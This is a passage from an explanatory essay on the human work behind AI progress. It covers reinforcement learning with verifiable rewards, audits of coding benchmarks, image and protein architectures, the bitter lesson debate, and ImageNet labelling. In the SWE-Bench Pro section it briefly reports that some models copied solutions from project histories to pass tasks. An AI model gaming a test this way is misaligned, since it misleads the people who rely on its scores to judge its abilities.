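where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose, leaving the markers aside, that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for the wrong ones. After 10,400 steps, the model had learned from about five million answers that no person had to grade.

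On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the share to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward didn't include anything for checking one's work, but training reinforced it because it led to more correct answers.

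People still made several choices. DeepSeek selected the problems and needed a correct answer or a set of tests for each. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. After 8,200 steps it doubled the maximum length of an answer, which made both accuracy and length jump. The word "wait", a famous sign of self-correction, became common around the same time, possibly in part because of the new limit.

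The model had also seen plenty of reasoning during pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore learned without demonstrations only in the last stage of its training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of more readable examples, produced with help from human annotators, and a reward that rose with the proportion of words in the right language. In an experiment on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable answers, but the company could not have used coding scores to decide whether readability was worth the loss.

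### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning

If this kind of training only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, then most of R1-Zero's ability came from pretraining, and so from text that people wrote. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made good solutions more frequent but created no new patterns of reasoning.

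*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also from 2025, disputes the metric. A model with many tries can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and pass@k counts this as a success. When the paper's evaluation required the reasoning to be right as well, training helped at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem of lucky guesses. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They also got similar results on code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. But they checked few problems by hand, so the disagreement about maths remains open.

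The formula for $A_i$ explains part of the pattern. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training lowered their pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, and showed it a teacher's worked solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. These models ended 9.8 points above the base models. A few dozen demonstrations seem to have helped where millions of automatic grades might not have, although the method also adjusted the difficulty of the practice problems, which may explain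 some of the gain.

Other work finds that verifiable rewards can produce something new in a model without a teacher. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in training and significant by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models learn to combine simple skills into longer chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way.

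The evidence for new combinations of known skills looks fairly good, but the evidence for wholly new skills is weak. This is less of a limitation than it sounds, since much human discovery also combines known steps. Greater reliability is also valuable in itself, because a model that is right once in 256 tries is useful only to someone who can tell which try is right.

### Fields with exact feedback

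The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs tests of general intelligence. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that reasoning models now allow automation in any domain where the base model has enough knowledge and there is an exact measure of correctness. Both are expensive to provide, so the foundation expects automation to spread first to fields where the investment pays. It concludes that even the latest reasoning models are still "bottlenecked by human intelligence".

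The claim is only about when automation is possible. DeepSeek's results suggest that models can still improve where exact feedback is missing. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero had a win rate of 24.7% and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 87.6%, although the two scored nearly the same on the AIME. The largest gain, from 62.1% to 87.6%, came in the final round of training, which included the preference rewards. Part of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that AI judges rate highly, since a judge model also produced the comparisons used in training. But in January 2025, R1 also tied for first place in the style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers.

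In August 2026, Yang and colleagues still wrote that progress on open-ended tasks was difficult because reliable rewards are harder to obtain. Their examples include creative writing, where very different answers may be good, and long tasks whose consequences appear late. This fits the foundation's view of where progress is easiest. The view is hard to test more strictly because a field without an exact measure for training also lacks one for testing. A convincing counterexample would be a field such as literary editing where experts consistently preferred a model's work to that of good professionals without knowing which was which.

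The set of problems with exact feedback can also grow. DeepSeek excluded proofs from its training data, but once someone has stated a theorem in a formal language, a proof checker can verify a proof of it exactly. A field may therefore lack exact feedback only because nobody has built the checker yet. This supports the foundation's point that people's work on verifiers matters, but one piece of that work can make exact feedback available for a very large number of problems.

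### How a coding benchmark wore out

The foundation gives programming as its example of a field with verifiers, but the tests used there are often far from exact. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix. It passes if its version satisfies tests that the original code failed and does not break anything that worked before. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, three to each task.

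In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers on each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

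- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault, while the tests came from a repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it.

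Models had also seen some of the answers. The tasks come from public projects that many model developers use as training data. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the task did not mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning recalled it from the release notes of a later version of the software. A rising score could therefore reflect better programming or more exposure to the benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed".

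OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. A model that didn't cheat could hardly have scored above 70% if all the broken tasks had rejected correct solutions, but some had tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

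AI agents helped with this second audit by running tests and examining failed attempts, and five engineers reviewed each suspect task. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, compared with 200 in the agents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

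## Designing the architecture

Besides the task and the score, people choose the form of the model. This choice mattered for LeNet-5, since a plain network trained on the same digits made about five times as many errors. LeNet-5's designers used its pattern of connections to build in knowledge about images that the plain network had not learned from 60,000 examples.

### What a convolution assumes

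That pattern is the convolution, and counting weights shows how strong an assumption it makes. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image recognition. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the first layer has to produce 64 feature maps of the same size, each recording where in the image one pattern occurs, such as an edge at a particular angle. That makes 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 outputs. The number of weights then depends on how many inputs each output draws on, and on whether outputs share weights:

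| Type of layer | Inputs per output | Sets of weights | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 150,528 | one for every output | about 480 billion |
| 3 × 3 patches, no sharing | 27 | one for every output | about 87 million |
| Convolution | 27 | one for every map | 1,728 |

The fully connected layer alone would have nearly three times as many parameters as the whole of GPT-3. Limiting each output to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels divides the count by about 5,600. Using the same 27 weights at all 50,176 positions in a map then brings it down to 27 × 64 = 1,728. In symbols, the output of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

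$$z_k(i,j) = \sum_{c=1}^{3}\;\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\;\sum_{b=-1}^{1} w_k(a,b,c)\; x(i+a,\; j+b,\; c)$$

where $x$ is the image and $c$ runs over the three colours. The weights $w_k$ do not depend on $i$ or $j$. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the pattern of responses also moves ten pixels to the right, and the network does not have to learn the cat again in its new place.

A convolutional layer processes an image in small patches, on the assumption that nearby pixels matter most to one another. It applies the same weights to every patch, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting everywhere. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) calls these assumptions strong and mostly correct. The network it describes, first published in 2012 and known as AlexNet, sorted photographs into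 1,000 classes considerably better than any earlier system and led much of the field to take up neural networks. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto point out that a fully connected network could compute the same outputs, but is much harder to train and more likely to memorise its examples. Convolution helps because it rules out almost everything a fully connected layer could do while keeping most of the useful settings.

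Weight sharing is a poor assumption when position carries meaning. The Facebook system described in *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) first rotated and warped every face so that the eyes, nose and mouth landed in standard places. An eyebrow detector is then of little use near the chin, so the designers gave up sharing in several later layers. Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) found a simpler failure in *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution*, where they trained networks to light up the pixel at a given pair of coordinates. Ordinary convolutional networks never learned this perfectly, but networks that also received each pixel's coordinates as extra inputs did, and they trained far faster.

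The sharing also covers only shifts in position, so a convolutional network has to learn from examples what an object looks like upside down, further away or under a yellow lamp. TechTalks' *Understanding the limits of CNNs, one of AI's greatest achievements* (2020) reports a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, called convolutional networks flawed for such reasons and proposed a replacement that would represent viewpoint explicitly, but it did not catch on. A network can still work despite a wrong assumption, as Goldblum and colleagues' results on tables of airline data showed.

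### Vision transformers

The main challenge to convolution came from an architecture that Google researchers had designed for translating text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, lets every token collect information from every other token:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

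For each token $i$, the network uses learned weights to compute three lists of $d$ numbers, $q_i$, $k_i$ and $v_i$. The better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, the more of $v_j$ goes into the result for token $i$. In attention, the content of each input therefore determines which tokens combine, whereas in a convolution the designers decide this in advance.

In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied this to pictures. They cut each image into 16-by-16-pixel squares, so a 224-by-224 image became 196 squares, and treated the squares like words in a sentence. Apart from the cutting, the design contained almost no information about which squares were neighbours. The network learned a list of numbers for each position. After training, nearby positions had similar lists, so the network had learned the grid layout from the data.

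They compared these vision transformers with convolutional networks after training on three collections of labelled images, always testing on the same benchmark, ImageNet:

| Training images | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | convolutional networks ahead |
| 14 million | about level |
| 303 million | vision transformers ahead, 88.6% to 87.5% |

On the largest collection, the best vision transformer also needed only about a quarter of the computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that training on enough data works better than building in assumptions.

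Later comparisons complicate that conclusion at both ends of the scale. In *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers & Distillation through Attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained a vision transformer on the smallest collection alone and reached about 82%, compared with about 78% for the original design of the same size. The gain came largely from adding altered copies of the training images, such as crops, mirror images, recoloured versions and blends of two pictures. These copies restored, through the data, some of the knowledge missing from the architecture. A person who adds mirror images, for example, is using the knowledge that a mirrored cat is still a cat.

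Convolutional networks have since caught up with transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained a standard convolutional network from 2015 with methods developed for transformers. This alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and further changes to the design made such networks competitive with the transformers of the time. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. Their best result, 90.4%, was comparable to those of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. Part of the transformer's early lead apparently came from better training. With billions of images, the convolutional assumption seems to make little difference, and it helps mainly when examples are scarce.

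### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Examples are scarce in biology, where determining one protein's shape by experiment can take months. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. In a blind test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

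AlphaFold 2's designers built a lot of biology and geometry into the network. Much of it compares the protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that change together during evolution are probably in contact. Another part keeps a record for every pair of amino acids and updates these records in triangles of amino acids, since the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The last part treats each amino acid as a small rigid body that can move and turn, and its arithmetic guarantees that rotating the whole protein rotates the predicted structure in the same way.

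AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented in *Accurate Structure Prediction of Biomolecular Interactions with AlphaFold 3*, keeps only some of this:

| Built-in knowledge | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with related proteins | a large part of the network | a much smaller part |
| Records for pairs, updated in triangles | yes | yes |
| Amino acids as rigid bodies, side chains as angles | yes | no, it places individual atoms |
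| Turning the molecule turns the answer | guaranteed by the design | learned from randomly turned examples |
| Training penalties for impossible bonds and overlapping atoms | yes | no |

AlphaFold 3 replaces the dropped parts with diffusion, a fairly generic method also used to generate images. The model starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure.

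AlphaFold 3 dropped these assumptions without losing accuracy. On single proteins it scored slightly higher than the latest version of its predecessor, about 87 against 85.5 on a scale of 100. It correctly predicted about 63% of the contacts between antibodies and their targets, up from 30%. These results show that the system could manage without the assumptions, but not that dropping them helped, because AlphaFold 3 also had new training data and a new training method. An earlier hint came in 2021, when Jumper and colleagues found that removing only the rotation-proof arithmetic reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy slightly.

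This design had drawbacks. In one test on small molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions contained mirror-image errors, and some predictions of large complexes had overlapping atoms. It also tended to predict compact shapes for stretches of protein that are actually floppy. Abramson and colleagues dealt with this by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training data. As with the mirrored cats, training examples supplied knowledge that was no longer built into the architecture.

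*SimpleFold* (2025), by Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple, went further by dropping the pair records and the triangles. Its model was close to a standard transformer, with three billion parameters, and came near AlphaFold 2's accuracy on common tests. But it learned from about nine million structures, nearly all of them predicted by earlier systems, and it took its description of each protein from a separate pretrained model. The result is good evidence that a general architecture can hold this knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it could have acquired the knowledge from experimental structures alone, of which there are only a couple of hundred thousand.

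### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) had already generalised from such cases, arguing that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In Sutton's account, researchers build in what they know about a problem, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the benefit levels off and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use any amount of it, chiefly search and learning, keep improving. Building in knowledge and scaling up need not conflict in principle, but Sutton says that they do in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other.

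Sutton's examples include the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones, though Sutton grants that networks in 2019 still used convolution and certain invariances. He recommends building in only methods that let a system discover things, not what people have already discovered.

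The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that this account considers only one kind of human effort. Convolution is itself a human design, and Brooks thought it pedantic to make a network learn from scratch that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. Networks also made mistakes because they lacked other built-in knowledge. One took a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can judge colour in almost any light. A big enough training set might teach a network the same thing, but people would have to assemble it and put the knowledge into its labels. People also design the network and the training procedure. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave out all this work, and wanted comparisons to include the total cost of a solution, including electricity.

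The image and protein results support Brooks's point that human knowledge often moves instead of disappearing. They fit less well with his claim that most machine-learning problems need a specific architecture designed by a person. That was a fair description in 2019, and even in 2021 a Stanford panel, in AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, gave "transformers for language and convolutional nets for vision" as its example of using the right architecture for the right job. By then vision transformers had begun to blur that division, and in 2026 much the same architecture handles text, images, sound and proteins.

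Sutton has since moved closer to Brooks's view on data but proposes a different remedy. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was unclear whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous computation but also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge as text. Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be one more example of people relying too much on what they already know. David Silver and Sutton made a similar case that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

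Developments since then only partly fit this forecast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of learning from experience. But both models were first trained on human text, as are the strongest models of 2026.

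### How much design contributes at the frontier

Measurements suggest that better designs have contributed substantially to progress, contrary to a crude reading of Sutton that credits computation alone. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also observed that gains from better methods multiply the gains from better hardware, so both matter.

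Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still described computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers need many trial runs to find out which new methods work.

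Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put a number on the yearly gain. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that the score $C$ depends on the training computation $F$ like this:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much additional computation improves a model, and $b$ stands for everything else that improves it. Three families of Meta's Llama models were used to estimate $k$, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

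The estimate is very uncertain. The three families separately gave factors of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. "Everything else" also includes better training data, so only part of the factor of 6 comes from architecture.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024) that efficiency had increased about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small models with and without particular improvements. The improvements they tested, including the transformer, together increased efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another.

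Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. Before the transformer, the usual choice for text was the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this trend continues up to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352, out of a total of 3,360 that they could account for. That is 72% of the progress when measured in logarithms, which suit gains that multiply. A better balance between model size and the amount of data supplied another factor of 3.7, and everything else supplied a factor of 2.6.

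The figure of 352 may not hold for large models, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. Small experiments have misled researchers before. The better balance between model size and data corrected advice that Kaplan and others gave in 2020, which was wrong partly because their test models were too small. Ho's earlier paper put the transformer's contribution at a factor of 7, or about 20% of the total, though Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a factor of 60, which would be about 40%. Even 20% is a large share for one invention.

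Since the transformer, data may have mattered more than design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the data and model recipes of 2019 with those of 2025, at a fixed and fairly small amount of computation. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 data were web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 data came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, because the starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for gains that come largely from data, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

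In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The loss figures alone can't show how much of this acceleration came from new architectures, better data or more computation.

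### General designs and knowledge of one task

People can contribute a lot to a system's efficiency without necessarily making it narrow. One way to tell whether a design choice ties a system to its domain is to ask what people would have to change before the system could do something else. AlphaFold 2's side-chain angles exist only in amino acids. Replacing them with plain atoms allowed AlphaFold 3 to handle DNA, RNA and small drug molecules, which AlphaFold 2 could not represent. Attention needed hardly any change to go from sentences to squares of an image. Convolution falls between the two. It suits any grid where nearby points are related, and DeepMind used it for the Go board in AlphaZero as well as for photographs.

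Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain they could trace came from two general inventions, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Neither contains anything specific to law, chemistry or French. Designing them took a great deal of human intelligence, but people did that work once, and it now helps with every task the model is used for.

Kriuk argues that dependence on human specification has grown, because a frontier model of 2026 takes vastly more people to build and run than a narrow model did in 2016. That may well be true per model, but it is almost certainly false per task, since one frontier model does work that would once have needed thousands of separate systems, each with its own designers. Many of the people Kriuk counts select data, write demonstrations and judge answers rather than work on architecture, though much of their work does concern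 particular tasks.

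## Supplying labels, demonstrations and expert judgments

A general design still needs examples to learn from, and people supply those too. They labeled 60,000 images of digits to train LeNet-5. To train a language model in 2026, they may write a legal problem and a checklist for grading the answer, and build a working copy of the software a lawyer would use.

### What a label does in training

An image classifier gives every possible class a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $p_k$ is the probability for class $k$ and $y$ is the labelled class, the usual loss, measured in bits, is

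$$L = -\log_2 p_y$$

An untrained network that gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 10 bits. The loss falls to 1 bit when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.5, and to zero when that probability reaches 1.

Gradient descent raises the score of the labelled class in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class, and lowers every other score in proportion to that class's probability, $p_k$. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "tiger" and 0.2 for "tiger cat", and the label is "tiger cat". Training pushes "tiger cat" up with a strength of 0.8 and "tiger" down with a strength of 0.7. It does the same even if the photograph shows a tiger, because the label is the loss formula's only source for the right answer.

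### How people made ImageNet

The best-known set of hand-labelled images is ImageNet, the collection AlexNet became known for classifying. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, each with a short definition. WordNet has about 80,000 noun sets. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each.

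They entered the synonyms into several image search engines, added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category, but typically only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

The candidate images for ImageNet had to be sorted by people. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall that the team first planned to hire students. Checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories, with three people viewing each image at a rate of two images a second, would have taken 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work. The team also considered giving software part of the job, but decided that "machine-generated datasets can only match the best algorithms of the time". It eventually used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people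 do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

A worker saw a batch of candidates with the category's definition and marked the images that contained the object. Some categories needed more votes than others, so at least ten people voted on a first sample from each. Deng and colleagues used the results to work out how far to trust later votes:

| Votes on an image | Confidence that it shows a cat | Confidence that it shows a Burmese cat |
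|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

Voting on an image continued until the confidence reached a preset threshold.

Most researchers use a smaller version of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories chosen by the organisers of a yearly competition. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers first drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones. For 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. This version has 120 dog breeds, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (on which researchers usually report scores) and 100,000 images for the final test.

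### How many bits the labels hold

Picking one of 1,000 classes takes at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits, so all the training labels together hold at most

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 9.97 \approx 12.8 \text{ million bits} \approx 1.6 \text{ megabytes}$$

The labels for AlexNet's training images take up less space than many single phone photographs. The images themselves, uncompressed at 224 by 224 pixels, take up about 193 gigabytes, or 120,000 times as much. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted in the AlexNet paper that ten bits of label per image were too few to determine 60 million parameters without a lot of memorising. This was one reason they added altered copies of the images.

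The figure of 12.8 million bits is the most information the labels can give a learner that already has the images and the list of classes. The true amount is lower, because the images contain clues about their classes. If a network already gives the right class a probability of 90%, the label adds only 0.15 bits.

But the count is a poor measure of human contribution. A wrong label takes up as many bits as a right one, and the total leaves out the choice of the 1,000 classes and every decision to reject a candidate. Most of the ten bits came from the search query, since a worker's yes or no carries at most one bit. The query worked because somebody had already written "Burmese cat" near the picture, so even the standard example of hand labelling relied on text that people had written for other purposes.

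### What later audits found

ImageNet's makers checked 1,500 of the test images and found five wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7%. Later audits of the validation set found far more errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers saw the labelled object. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) gives the resulting error rate as 5.83%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had a trained team of seven annotate the validation images from scratch. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from any class.

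The auditors also disagree with one another. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared earlier audits and found that about 57% of the validation images appeared in more than one. The audits gave identical labels for only a little over half of those images, or 33% of the whole validation set.

Many of the errors arose because workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, without seeing the alternatives. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the images in that class include striped house cats, South American wild cats and real tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran a separate model over the class, it identified 24% of the training images as tigers. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, although people now use the words interchangeably. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires,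 but workers filled the class with sunglasses. More votes would not have fixed these problems, because they come from the class definitions.

Errors of this kind can also become concentrated in later tests. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of difficult pictures, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) matched these pictures with an earlier audit, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), in which five people judged each doubtful image. The raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of the matched pictures, compared with 6% of the validation set. Choosing pictures for which models disagree with the label evidently also selects pictures with bad labels.

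A model can give the correct answer where the human label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer or combined it with their own about half the time. With the corrected ImageNet labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on labelled images, but by 5 to 6% for general language models that accept images. A likely reason is that the first group had learned some of the mistakes in ImageNet's original labels.

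### Text and captions

Pretraining removed the need for most of this labelling. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Their model, CLIP, learned to match each image to its text among thousands of others. To use it as a classifier, a person writes a phrase such as "a photo of a tiger cat" for every class, and CLIP picks the phrase that best fits the image. It classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without training on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labels, about the same accuracy as a standard convolutional network from 2015 that was trained on all of them.

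The captions are still a human input, because their writers knew what was in the pictures, even if they were only trying to sell furniture or share a photo. Ordinary text is a far larger input of the same kind, since it contains answers, arguments and corrections that people wrote for one another.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the models, even at low wages. This is a useful but one-sided measure of how much the models depend on human writing, because people had already written the text for other readers and it can be reused to train other models. But the estimate does show that nobody could have built these models by commissioning the text. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue calls the internet a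 "one-time civilizational subsidy" to AI and estimates the useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens.

Roitblat complains that models only report solutions "that people have found and written about". But people also learn from a culture they did not make. Mathematicians inherit the number system, the notation and nearly all the theorems, yet we still credit them with their new proofs. The source of someone's knowledge does not determine what they can do with it, as the AI proofs of open conjectures show.

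A better objection is that models need far more of the culture than people do. A teenager has heard and read perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on trillions. willdepue remarks that a person can learn a subject from one textbook where a model might need the equivalent of hundreds, and that models are weakest in subjects the web barely covers. If so, borrowing from the culture matters mainly because it leaves models dependent on people in subjects that people have not written much about. These include much working knowledge, which exists only inside companies or in people's heads.

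### Demonstrations and preferences

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might carry on with a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, described how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, and the work went as follows:

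1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations by predicting each answer token by token, just as in pretraining.
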